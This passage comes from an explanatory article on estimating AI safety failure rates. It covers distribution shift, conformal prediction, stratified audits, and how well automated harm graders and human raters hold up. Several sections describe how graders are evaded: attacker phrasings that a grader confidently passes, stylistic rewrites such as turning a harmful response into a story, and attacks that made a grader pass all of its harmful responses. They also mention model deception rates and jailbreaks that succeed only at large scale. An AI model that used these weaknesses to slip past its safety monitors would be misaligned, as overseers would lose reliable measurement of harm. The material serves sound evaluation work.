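| Activity wrongly recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was nearly exact when the customers themselves had changed. Under the software fault, it was less accurate than making no adjustment, because it treated active customers with missing records as inactive. Safety testers could make the same mistake if a logging fault removed tool calls from transcripts. Agentic requests would then look like ordinary ones, and reweighting would lower the estimated failure rate even though the system was no safer. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the software that produces the records, so testers know which kind of change to reproduce on their labelled data. Their approach generally improved the estimates,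 although they tested it on faults they had introduced themselves.

If the shift is in how common each label is, testers can correct their prevalence estimates using a known table of the grader's errors. Old data can also give a rough answer without weighting by request type. OpenAI found that 95% of the failure rates it predicted from WildChat's older public conversations were within a factor of 11 of the production rates.

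### Estimating a grader's accuracy without labels

Importance weighting uses only the inputs. Other methods also use the grader's outputs on the new data, such as its stated confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes one such method, average thresholded confidence. Suppose a grader was right on 900 of 1,000 labelled answers. Testers sort those answers by the grader's confidence and set a threshold so that 100 fall below it, matching the number of errors. They then apply the same threshold to later answers. If 250 of 1,000 fall below it, they estimate that the grader's accuracy has dropped to 75%.

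The threshold doesn't have to separate right from wrong verdicts perfectly. For example, 60 of the 100 verdicts below it might be wrong and 40 right, while another 40 wrong verdicts lie above it. The two groups of 40 cancel, so the total is right on the old data. On later data, the estimate is useful only if they still roughly cancel. If attackers find a phrasing that the grader confidently marks as harmless, wrong verdicts above the threshold will increase while the number of verdicts below it stays the same, and the estimate will remain at 90%.

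A second approach estimates graders' average error rate from how often they disagree, which testers can measure without labels. Testers train several graders in the same way with different random seeds and run them all on the new data. Suppose that 80% of the texts that 80% of graders call harmful are in fact harmful. A randomly chosen grader is wrong about one of these texts if it calls a harmful text harmless or a harmless one harmful, which has probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Two randomly chosen graders disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.32. If the share of graders that call a text harmful matches the share of such texts that are harmful at every level, the average disagreement rate equals the average error rate.

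That condition is hard to meet, and new attacks may well break it. Graders built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all miss a new kind of attack they will agree with each other perfectly, so agreement doesn't put an upper limit on their error rates. Disagreement does give a lower limit, even when the condition fails. When two graders give different verdicts on whether a text is harmful, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 10% of texts, their error rates add up to at least 10%, so at least one grader has an error rate of 5% or more.

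### Changes that leave no trace in unlabelled data

All these methods fail under pure concept shift, where only the correct labels change, and no improvement to them could fix this. Imagine two worlds that contain exactly the same later texts. In the first, every text has the same correct label as before. In the second, extremists have adopted a phrase as their slogan, as in the earlier example, and the posts that contain it, a fifth of the total, are now hateful. A label-free method takes as input the old labelled data, the new texts, and whatever scores the graders assign to those texts. All of these are identical in both worlds, so the method must give the same answer in both. (If it involves random choices, it gives each answer with the same probability.)

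Suppose a grader was 90% accurate and correctly passed all the posts containing the phrase. It is still 90% accurate in the first world but only 70% accurate in the second. A method that estimates 90% is therefore right in the first world and off by 20 points in the second. An estimate of 80% is off by 10 points in both, and any other estimate would be off by more than 10 points in one of them. Tests for detecting the change have the same problem, because any test would raise an alarm equally often in both worlds, and in the first world every alarm would be false.

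People can still learn about the change in other ways. A moderator may read about the slogan in a newspaper, or the company may have rewritten its own policy. The texts may also change when their meaning does, for example if the slogan suddenly becomes popular. Unlabelled data would then show the rise in its use, but someone would have to read the posts to find out that their meaning had changed.

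Drift alarms have the same limit. A typical alarm uses a statistical test to compare recent inputs with those from a reference period, and alerts staff when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. An alert is therefore evidence that the inputs, or the records of them, have changed, but it does not establish that performance has changed. Leest and colleagues note that drift measures correlate weakly with losses in performance. They point out that losing a whole group of data columns may do a model little harm, while a short delay in updating one other feature may do a lot.

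With enough traffic, an alarm will also detect changes too small to matter. If agentic requests rise from 10% to 10.2% between two weeks with a million requests each, the difference is more than four standard errors and almost any test will flag it. At the failure rates in the earlier example, the overall failure rate would rise only from 1.90% to 1.92%. An alarm is most useful as a reason to label some of the new data. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since the alarm cannot detect a change in the correct labels if the inputs stay the same.

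### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction lets a grader return a set of possible labels instead of just one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct label. Testers start with a calibration set of labelled examples that the grader has not trained on. For each example, they calculate a score, such as 1 minus the probability the grader gave the correct label. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest score as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, then for a new text the grader returns every label that it gives a probability of at least 0.3. A text with a 95% probability of being harmful gets only the label "harmful". A text with a 60% probability gets both labels, and the team might send it to a human reviewer.

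If the new text comes from the same source as the 99 calibration texts, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked together, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. This guarantee holds even if the grader is poor, although a poor grader will often return both labels. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the data would be equally probable in any order. A shift in the data breaks exchangeability because the new texts differ systematically from the calibration texts.

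Under covariate shift, importance weights can restore the guarantee. Testers weight each calibration score by *w*(*x*), so an agentic request in the earlier example counts nine times as much as an ordinary question. They also reserve a share of the total weight for the new text and treat its unknown score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative share reaches 90%. If the new text is so unusual that its share exceeds 10%, no finite threshold exists and the grader has to return both labels. With 99 calibration texts whose weights average 1, this happens when the new text's weight exceeds 11.

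This version requires that the correct label for a given text has not changed, that every kind of later text could have appeared in the calibration data, and that the weights are exact. Testers nearly always have to estimate the weights, so they get only approximate coverage. The guarantee is also an average over all texts. If a tenth of requests are agentic, a grader could cover the correct label for 98% of ordinary requests and only 18% of agentic ones and still average 90%.

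Open-ended answers pose a further problem because they have no fixed list of possible labels. *SAFER*, a method for answering questions with language models, samples several answers and filters them to form its set. It allows the system to abstain because a limited number of samples may not include an acceptable answer, as earlier methods had assumed it always would.

### Random audits and the rule of three

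Someone has to label new data to learn whether the correct labels have changed. The simplest audit is to have people review a random sample of later conversations. Every conversation has the same chance of being selected, so the failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate across all later conversations, whatever has shifted.

If the reviewers find no failures, the rate may still be above zero. When the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of finding no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result does not rule out at the 95% level. For small *p*, this upper bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the reviewers find no failures in 3,000 cases, the upper bound is about 0.1%.

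Even a bound of 0.1% would allow up to 10,000 failures a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. Williams and colleagues measured a form of deception that occurred in about 35 cases per 100,000 turns. A random sample of 3,000 turns would contain no such cases about a third of the time. In a post about forecasting rare behaviours, Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak technique that fails in thousands of attempts during an evaluation but works after about a million in real use. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, 3,000 attempts would all fail 99.7% of the time, while a million attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

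The bound also assumes the results are independent. Three thousand clean results on the templated jailbreaks in JailbreaksOverTime may be worth only about 150 independent ones, which would give a bound closer to 2% than 0.1%. The bound applies only to the population that was randomly sampled, so 3,000 clean results from ordinary questions put no limit on how often agentic requests fail.

### Stratified audits

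Random sampling wastes most labels when failures are rare. In a stratified audit, testers divide the data into groups, called strata, and sample each at its own rate. Suppose a provider has 100,000 conversations and can label 1,000. A classifier flags 2,000 of them. Unknown to the provider, 20% of the flagged conversations are failures, as are 0.1% of the other 98,000, which makes 498 failures in all (about 0.5%). A random sample of 1,000 would contain about five failures. The table shows how the precision of the estimated failure rate depends on how the provider divides the labels between the two strata.

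| Labels for flagged conversations | Labels for the rest | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, about 20 | About 980 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.14 |
| 205 | 795 | 0.12 |

The best division gives most of the labels to conversations that the classifier did *not* flag. These conversations fail far less often, but there are so many of them that a small error in their failure rate has a large effect on the total. With this division, 1,000 labels give an estimate as precise as about 3,300 random ones would. The provider can't know the ideal division in advance, but a small pilot audit can approximate it reasonably well.

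A stratified sample deliberately over-represents some conversations, so testers must weight each one by the inverse of its selection probability. In the equal division, the provider selects one in four flagged conversations and one in 196 of the others, so each failure in the first group counts as 4 and each in the second as 196. If reviewers find 100 failures among the flagged conversations and one among the rest, the estimate is 400 + 196 = 596 failures, or 0.6%. Without weighting, the estimated failure rate would be 101 in 1,000, or about 10%.

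Weighting removes the bias because a failure with selection probability *π* adds 1/*π* to the total if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so it contributes exactly 1 on average. The algebra is the same as for importance weighting, but here the auditors set the probabilities and so know the weights exactly. The method works only if every conversation has some chance of selection. An audit that covers only flagged conversations cannot measure what the classifier missed. Even if auditors checked 500 of the 98,000 unflagged conversations and found no failures, there could still be nearly 600 failures in that group, by the rule of three.

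Developers can take the same approach further when they generate the test data themselves. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tests ways to estimate how often random inputs would make a small language model produce a particular word or fragment. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, too low for ordinary sampling within the study's budget. One method, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs likely to produce the target and then reweights the results to correct for this. It gave better estimates than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to the randomness in a model's answers to a single request, and reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary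 sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer. If the altered sampling rarely reaches some kinds of failure, though, the estimate will probably be too low, and the sample may not reveal the problem.

### Choosing what to label automatically

Test-selection metrics are automatic rules for picking the most useful inputs to label. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of them, including random selection, on images of digits, steering angles for a self-driving car, Android apps and film reviews. The researchers used each rule to select between 50 and 200 inputs, then checked how close accuracy on those inputs came to accuracy on the full test set. They also measured how well the rules found errors and how much the selected inputs helped with retraining.

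The tests included five kinds of shift: corrupted inputs, adversarial inputs, data from later years, data from a different source and changes in how common each label was. Performance fell to between 43% and 57% on test sets where half the inputs were adversarial, but moved by less than three points when label frequency changed. Rules that chose a diverse set of inputs to label estimated accuracy better than rules designed to estimate it. The ranking of the rules did not clearly depend on the kind of shift, and for estimating accuracy it was largely stable across labelling budgets.

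This only modestly supports choosing diverse inputs for safety evaluations. The models had at most 19 million parameters, and none was a modern language model. None of the five shifts changed the correct label for a given input, although testers who label the selected inputs afresh could notice such a change. Many of these rules also give inputs an unknown chance of being selected, so auditors cannot correct for the selection or calculate an ordinary confidence interval. If a grader is 90% accurate, a random sample of 200 of its grades estimates that accuracy with a standard error of about two percentage points, which is enough for many audits. A rule that picks the inputs a grader is least sure about may be excellent for finding errors but poor for estimating overall accuracy, because the grader will usually be much less accurate on those inputs.

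OpenAI has developed a method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) for choosing the conversations most worth evaluating. It combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models, which are slower and more expensive to run. A logistic classifier is a simple model that turns an embedding into a probability. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Judging by the name, the method is probably a loop in which a reasoning model judges some conversations, a classifier learns from those judgements and scores many more, and the high-scoring conversations go to the reasoning model in the next round.

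A search of this kind could find far more failures per judgement than random sampling, which helps a team that wants examples to study or train on. It could also keep finding failures similar to those it started with. To estimate a failure rate from the results, the team would need to know each conversation's chance of selection, or use part of its budget for a separate random sample. Human reviewers would also have to label some of those conversations, because the reasoning model can misgrade them.

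## Do automated graders stay accurate on new models, attacks and topics?

Nearly every failure rate in AI safety depends on an automated grader, because paying people to read millions of outputs would cost too much. Testers usually check the grader against human labels once, then use it for months on new models, attacks and topics.

### How testers validate a grader

Testers typically ask people to label a few hundred outputs, then report how often the grader agrees with those labels. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested graders this way on 100 request-response pairs from one benchmark, with the majority vote of three experts as the reference label. The study used GPT-4 as its grader because it agreed with 92% of the labels, while a keyword-based grader agreed with 62%.

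The reported error rates imply that 38 of the responses were harmful and that GPT-4 missed five of them. With so few harmful cases, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 6% to 27%. More labels would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't make the 100 pairs more like the outputs the grader scores later.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes three ways later outputs differ from a validation set. Attacks can distort the text of a response, each model has its own way of writing, and some topics are harder to grade than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. Graders also differ in what they are built to detect. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six graders that researchers often use to decide whether an attack has succeeded. One counts indirect or incomplete help as a success, while another scores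 how specific and convincing the answer is. A team that switches from one to the other may get a different attack success rate from the same responses.

### An audit of four graders

*A Coin Flip for Safety* took 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set and put them to four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, both plainly and through four kinds of automated attack. A grader called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people labelled only those it flagged. They scored each output from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. A response that tried to help counted as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. The research team labelled 2,370 outputs itself, and contractors labelled another 4,272. When the team reviewed 90 of the assignments, the harmful-or-harmless labels agreed 95% of the time.

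The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of four other graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the main test, they balanced harmful and harmless outputs within each combination of model and attack, which left 2,746 outputs. Random guessing would therefore score 50%. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% for the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for those of the larger of two Gemma models. JailJudge's AUC on Llama 3.1 8B's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no choice of threshold would have separated harmful outputs from harmless ones well.

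Some requests were easier to grade than others. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which the graders did best, average accuracy rose to 70%. They used the same labels to pick those requests and to measure accuracy, so part of the gain may be luck.

Several figures in the paper are inconsistent. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one, although the two batches add up to 6,642. It mentions four attacks in one place and five in another, and gives the average accuracy before the selection of 41 requests as both 57% and 53%. Most importantly, it reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs but describes them as 78% and 22% of the total, when those counts give 22% and 78%. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says outputs became rarer as the harm score rose. If so, only about 22% of the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged were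 harmful.

### Why the sample matters

The near-chance accuracy comes from an unusual sample, since people labelled only what StrongREJECT had flagged. Medical statisticians use the term verification bias for the distortion that arises when a test result determines which cases get a reference label. It can occur, for example, when only patients with a positive scan have a biopsy.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. A screening grader flags 800 of the harmful outputs and 800 of the harmless ones, and people label only those 1,600. The table shows how a second grader would perform on the labelled outputs and on the rest.

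| Second grader | Flagged by the screen (labelled) | Not flagged by the screen (unlabelled) | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs it catches | 720 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 760 of 1,000 |
| Harmless outputs it passes | 240 of 800 | 8,120 of 8,200 | 8,360 of 9,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Specificity | 30% | 99% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 97% | 91% |

A team that looked only at the labelled outputs would overestimate the second grader's sensitivity, because it tends to miss the same harmful outputs as the screen, and those are not in the labelled set. The team would also greatly underestimate its specificity, because the screen has already removed the harmless outputs that are easy to recognise. An exact copy of the screening grader would flag all 1,600 labelled outputs and score 50%, however accurate it was overall. The scores near 50% in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could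 therefore be partly due to the four graders making the same mistakes as StrongREJECT.

The researchers chose this design because most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. The design is suitable for estimating how many reported successes are real, but it cannot measure a grader's overall sensitivity or specificity.

The HarmBench classifier does much better on other samples. Mu found that it agreed with human labels on 88.3% of 400 outputs, which included refusals. The models and attacks were also different, so the sampling may not explain the whole gap. Mu's second dataset leaves out refusals, and only 73 of its 330 responses are successful attacks. One grader was 85.5% accurate on it, but always answering "failed" would score 78%. Only 65% of the responses that grader flagged as successful attacks were successful.

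"Close to a coin flip" therefore fairly describes these graders' accuracy on outputs that another grader has flagged, but not on outputs in general. The flagged outputs still matter a great deal because every reported success comes from them.

### Multiplying attack success by precision

An attack success rate is usually the share of requests for which the grader flags at least one output. This rule favours attacks that make many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* allowed one method up to 10,000 attempts per request. Over that many attempts, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms, so almost every request would count as a success.

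To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the grader's precision for that attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the correction. Grader errors may therefore make an attack look like an advance, or a defence look like a failure, when it is not.

The correction removes false positives but ignores missed harms. The full equation for a set of outputs is:

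harmful share = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × share of unflagged outputs that are harmful

Multiplying the flag rate by precision counts only the harmful outputs that the screen flags. In the table above, the screen flags 16% of outputs with a precision of 50%, so the corrected figure is 8%, although 10% of the outputs are harmful.

Two audits that included unflagged responses show how much it can matter to leave out false negatives. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the grader marked 54.9% of responses as complying with a request, while human raters marked 29.7%. False positives made up 25.9% of all responses and false negatives only 0.7%. The grader's precision was therefore about 53%. Multiplying the grader's compliance rate by its precision gives 29.0%, which is 0.7 percentage points below the human figure because it omits the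 false negatives.

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the same correction would make the estimate worse. Two experts labelled 270 responses, and the grader missed 26 harmful ones while wrongly flagging 10. Its precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 responses, or 72%, were harmful. The grader had flagged only 66%, and multiplying by precision lowers this to 63%. (The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 responses. As shares of the harmless and harmful responses, both are about 13%.)

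The correction also mixes units, because the success rate is measured per request and precision is measured per output. If a grader flags three outputs for one request, and each has an independent 50% chance of being harmful, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. Multiplying the success rate by 50% would therefore understate it. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is harmful. A correction that uses both of the grader's error rates can account for harmful outputs the grader missed, provided those rates still hold on the new data.

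### Changes of style

A grader can lose accuracy even without an attack. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from an existing set with human labels and had a language model rewrite each one as a list, as a news report and as a story. A human annotator then labelled the new versions without seeing the graders' verdicts. These labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting changed the style but almost never the correct label.

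The table shows the share of harmful responses that each of four graders missed.

| Grader | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The largest increase, 24 percentage points, is the difference between missing 6 responses and missing 18. It is unlikely to be pure chance, but it is the largest of 12 comparisons and rests on only 50 harmful responses, so its exact size is uncertain. Llama Guard 3 had almost no trouble with stories, though it wrongly flagged three more harmless ones than before. (For WildGuard, the text of the paper gives an increase of 12 points, but its table gives 10.)

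The HarmBench classifier's false positive rate also fell on stories, from 22% to 14%. Such changes can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models both give harmful answers 10% of the time, but the newer one tends to answer in the form of a story. At the error rates Eiras and colleagues measured, the classifier would flag about 29% of the older model's answers and 19% of the newer model's. The developer could report that harmful answers had fallen by a third, even though only the style had changed.

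The same study tested three methods of misleading the graders. Two of them caused WildGuard, the most accurate of the four graders on the original responses, to classify all 50 harmful responses as safe. A ranking of graders on ordinary data may therefore not hold when someone is trying to mislead them.

If a grader makes the same errors on two systems, their ranking can still be correct when both scores are wrong. Researchers should check whether the grader's errors differ between the conditions they are comparing. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) did this for four versions of an experiment. One person labelled 250 outputs, with extra labels near the grader's threshold, and the researchers estimated how much using human verdicts would change each version's success rate. The changes ranged from a fall of 3.4 percentage points to a rise of 7.2. None of the main results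 reversed, but the gap between two of the versions would shift by nearly 11 points, enough to reverse a small difference.

### Do current frontier models grade better?

The graders in these two studies are small, specialised models from 2024 or earlier. No study discussed here repeats the audit with current frontier models, which might understand an unfamiliar style or a badly garbled response much better. The indirect evidence is mixed.

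The most encouraging result comes from *MUSE* (2026), which used GPT-5.2 to grade responses on a five-level scale. GPT-5.2 agreed with human raters nearly as well as two humans agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 compared with 0.61 (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement). However, it returned no valid grade for 30 of the 170 outputs because a content policy blocked them. If the blocked outputs are unusually harmful, leaving them out would make the tested model look safer than it is.

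Frontier models are better graders than small open models, but they lose much of that advantage on safety questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked graders which of two responses was better. On a general benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the same response as the reference standard 92% of the time, compared with 66% for five small open models. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the figures were 71% and 65%. Some of the gap may come from disputed labels in the safety dataset, and comparing two responses is a different task from deciding whether one is harmful. Still, a high score on general grading is weak evidence that a model grades safety well.

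Frontier models also disagree with each other when grading. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five of them graded the same 6,840 attempts, and one rated 20.0% harmful while another rated 66.5% harmful. Those two must have disagreed on at least 46.5% of the attempts, so at least one of them was wrong on 23% or more, but it's impossible to tell which without human labels.

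*aipsy-judge* (2026) found that none of three frontier models reliably graded the safety of mental-health conversations. The study compared the models' grades with one psychologist's judgement, so some of the disagreement may reflect that psychologist's own views.

Newer models may at least grade more consistently. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested how often graders changed their preference when researchers swapped the order of two answers. On a harder benchmark, seven of 16 graders did so at least 1.5 times as often, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often. But a grader can be consistently wrong, and the benchmarks did not focus on safety.

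A grader may also fail on new topics because it doesn't know what a word means. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, wrote 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024 and used them to test 13 graders, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No grader had an F1 above 67% when it received only the request. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by an average of six points, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. Some of the models may have learned the terms in training despite the researchers' efforts to prevent this, so the test may understate how hard new terms are for graders.

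Graders were much worse at adopting a new definition of harm. Alloula and colleagues changed the written safety policy in the grader's instructions, for example by declaring any mention of sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe. The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on one dataset, but the graders changed only about 5%. They changed more than twice as many when the instructions kept the same definitions but called the categories "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety. This suggests that the graders could understand the new rules but tended to apply the idea of safety they had learned in training. A company that pastes a rewritten usage policy into its grader's instructions may still be measuring compliance with something close to the old policy.

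### When graders agree

Many teams use several graders and take a majority vote, hoping that the other graders will outvote one grader's mistakes. This works well only if the graders make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still usually wrong. Three of the graders were right on 51% to 59% of outputs overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that all the others got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been about the same in both cases.

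*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The nine graders were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, by the formula for clustered rows with the whole panel as one cluster. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

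Choosing graders from different companies doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60 on safety pairs, which made the three worth about 1.4 independent graders. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy. Mislabelled pairs could explain part of this, since three accurate graders would all appear wrong wherever the reference label is wrong. Adding small open models to a panel of frontier models raised the effective number of graders. It also made the vote more accurate on the safety pairs, though only to 71%.

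A unanimous verdict is thus weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of graders. Teams can use disagreement to find outputs that people should review, but they also need to review some outputs on which all the graders agree. A single grader's confidence score can also help them choose which outputs to review, if it still means the same thing on the new data.

### Measuring accuracy on each new model and topic

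To check whether a grader stays accurate, testers need human labels for random samples of both flagged and unflagged outputs from each new model, attack method and topic. They should first fix the grader's version, instructions and threshold. They can then run it on all the outputs and sample randomly from those it flagged, those it didn't flag and those left ungraded. The raters should not know the grader's verdicts, and at least two people should label some of the outputs independently, because the human labels may also be in dispute.

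Suppose a new model produces 10,000 outputs on one topic and the grader flags 600 of them. Raters label 200 of the flagged outputs and find 120 harmful, which suggests 360 of the 600 are harmful. They also label 300 of the 9,400 unflagged outputs and find three harmful, which suggests the grader missed another 94. Its estimated sensitivity is 360 out of 454, or 79%, and its estimated specificity is about 97%.

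The sensitivity estimate is very uncertain. Finding three harmful outputs among 300 unflagged ones is compatible with a true share of 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 20 to 270 missed outputs. Even ignoring the uncertainty about the flagged outputs, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 57% to 95%. If the validation report gave a sensitivity of 90%, these 500 labels could not show whether it had changed. As in other stratified audits, most extra labels should go to the unflagged outputs.

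A second grader can make the search for missed harms more efficient. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) sampled outputs for human labelling according to the verdicts of two graders and reweighted the results. One grader's flags were right 14% of the time and the other's 79%. Human labellers found harm in 3 of 96 outputs that both graders had passed, so that group is still worth sampling even though most of it is harmless.

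The number of labels needed grows quickly with the number of models and topics. With four models and five topics, 500 labels for each of the 20 combinations would come to 10,000, more than all the labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A team that cannot collect that many could start with the combinations on which a release decision depends and state which ones it has not checked. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) partly does this, using 600 human-labelled responses to break down its grader's errors by type of harm and by target model. If 600 labels were split equally among 20 combinations, each would have only 30, enough to reveal a grader that fails badly on one model but too few to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

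## What can be concluded when people disagree about the correct label?

When raters disagree about an output, testers usually treat the majority's label as correct and ignore the reason for the disagreement. One rater may have made a mistake, the output may have more than one reasonable label, or the raters may have different views of what counts as harm. Adding raters reliably resolves the disagreement only when a mistake caused it.

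### Mistakes, unclear items and different values

A rater who skims a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer may mark it as violent. Few others will make the same mistake, so a majority vote corrects it. If each rater is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three raters is right 97% of the time and the majority of five is right 99% of the time.

Some outputs have no single correct label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. A task is ambiguous if raters lack context. For example, "you people never learn" could be a coach teasing a team or an insult to an ethnic group. A task is vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". A careful rater may find both labels reasonable and pick either. Adding raters gives a more precise estimate of how the votes divide but doesn't remove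 the disagreement.

Raters can also understand an output and still disagree about whether it is harmful, as with a joke about religion. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another consider an output harmful. If the first group makes up 30% of the raters, 38% of all raters will call the output harmful, and a majority vote will label it harmless. If the first group makes up 60%, the figure is 56%, and the vote will label it harmful. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not change either result. A company can settle the matter for its own purposes with a written policy, but the policy only decides whose definition of harm applies.

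To find out which kind of disagreement they have, testers can ask the same people to label some outputs again a few weeks later. Slips seldom recur, but differences in values usually do. Testers can also ask raters for their reasons and for every label they would accept. Automated graders are noisy too. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language-model judges score the same text inconsistently from one run to the next. Averaging several runs reduces that noise but doesn't remove errors the grader makes every time.

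A grammar experiment in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) shows what larger panels do and don't improve. The benchmark's designers meant one sentence in each pair to be acceptable and the other not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 19 pairs at most half of them chose the intended sentence. Tang and Qu drew random panels from these judges and tested how well each panel found the pairs whose label people did not support, using the remaining judges as the reference standard.

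| Panel | Unsupported pairs found | Share of the panel's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 47% | 16% |
| Three judges | 46% | 26% |
| Five judges | 44% | 32% |

Larger panels raised fewer false alarms but found no more of the unsupported pairs. The same happened with 112 unsupported pairs in Quebec French, probably because many of these pairs divide people almost evenly. If exactly half of all speakers accept a label, a panel of any odd size will reject it half the time. If 90% accept it, a single judge will reject it 10% of the time and a panel of five less than 1% of the time.

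### Who the raters are

Most safety datasets have too few ratings per item to show whether groups of people judge the same item differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) to fill this gap. In one part, 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. In the other, raters in the United States and India gave 990 conversations about 60 to 70 ratings each. The dataset records the raters' age, gender and ethnicity, so researchers can compare whole distributions of ratings between groups.

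Even 60 ratings of a single conversation are too few to measure group differences reliably. If they come from two groups of 30 and opinion is about evenly divided, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points could easily be chance. Patterns across hundreds of conversations are more informative. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed both parts of DICES and found strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. A team that balances its raters by gender and by ethnicity separately may therefore still leave out a group with distinct views. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to AI-generated images and again found that groups perceive harm differently, depending on the content.

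*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that people who had experienced harassment were more likely to rate online comments as toxic. Tuning a toxicity classifier to individual raters improved its accuracy by 86% on average. This suggests that much of the classifier's apparent error was stable disagreement between raters, because tuning can't predict raters' random mistakes.

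Disagreement between groups of raters doesn't establish which group is right. Sometimes the groups differ more in knowledge than in values. For example, if only members of a minority recognise a new slur, the majority label is wrong. If raters also misjudge one group's speech more often than another's, comparisons of error rates between those groups will be wrong.

### Letting raters accept more than one label

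In a forced-choice task, raters have to pick one label even if they find two reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking each rater for a response set, meaning every label the rater considers reasonable. They call it rating indeterminacy when a rater may accept more than one label.

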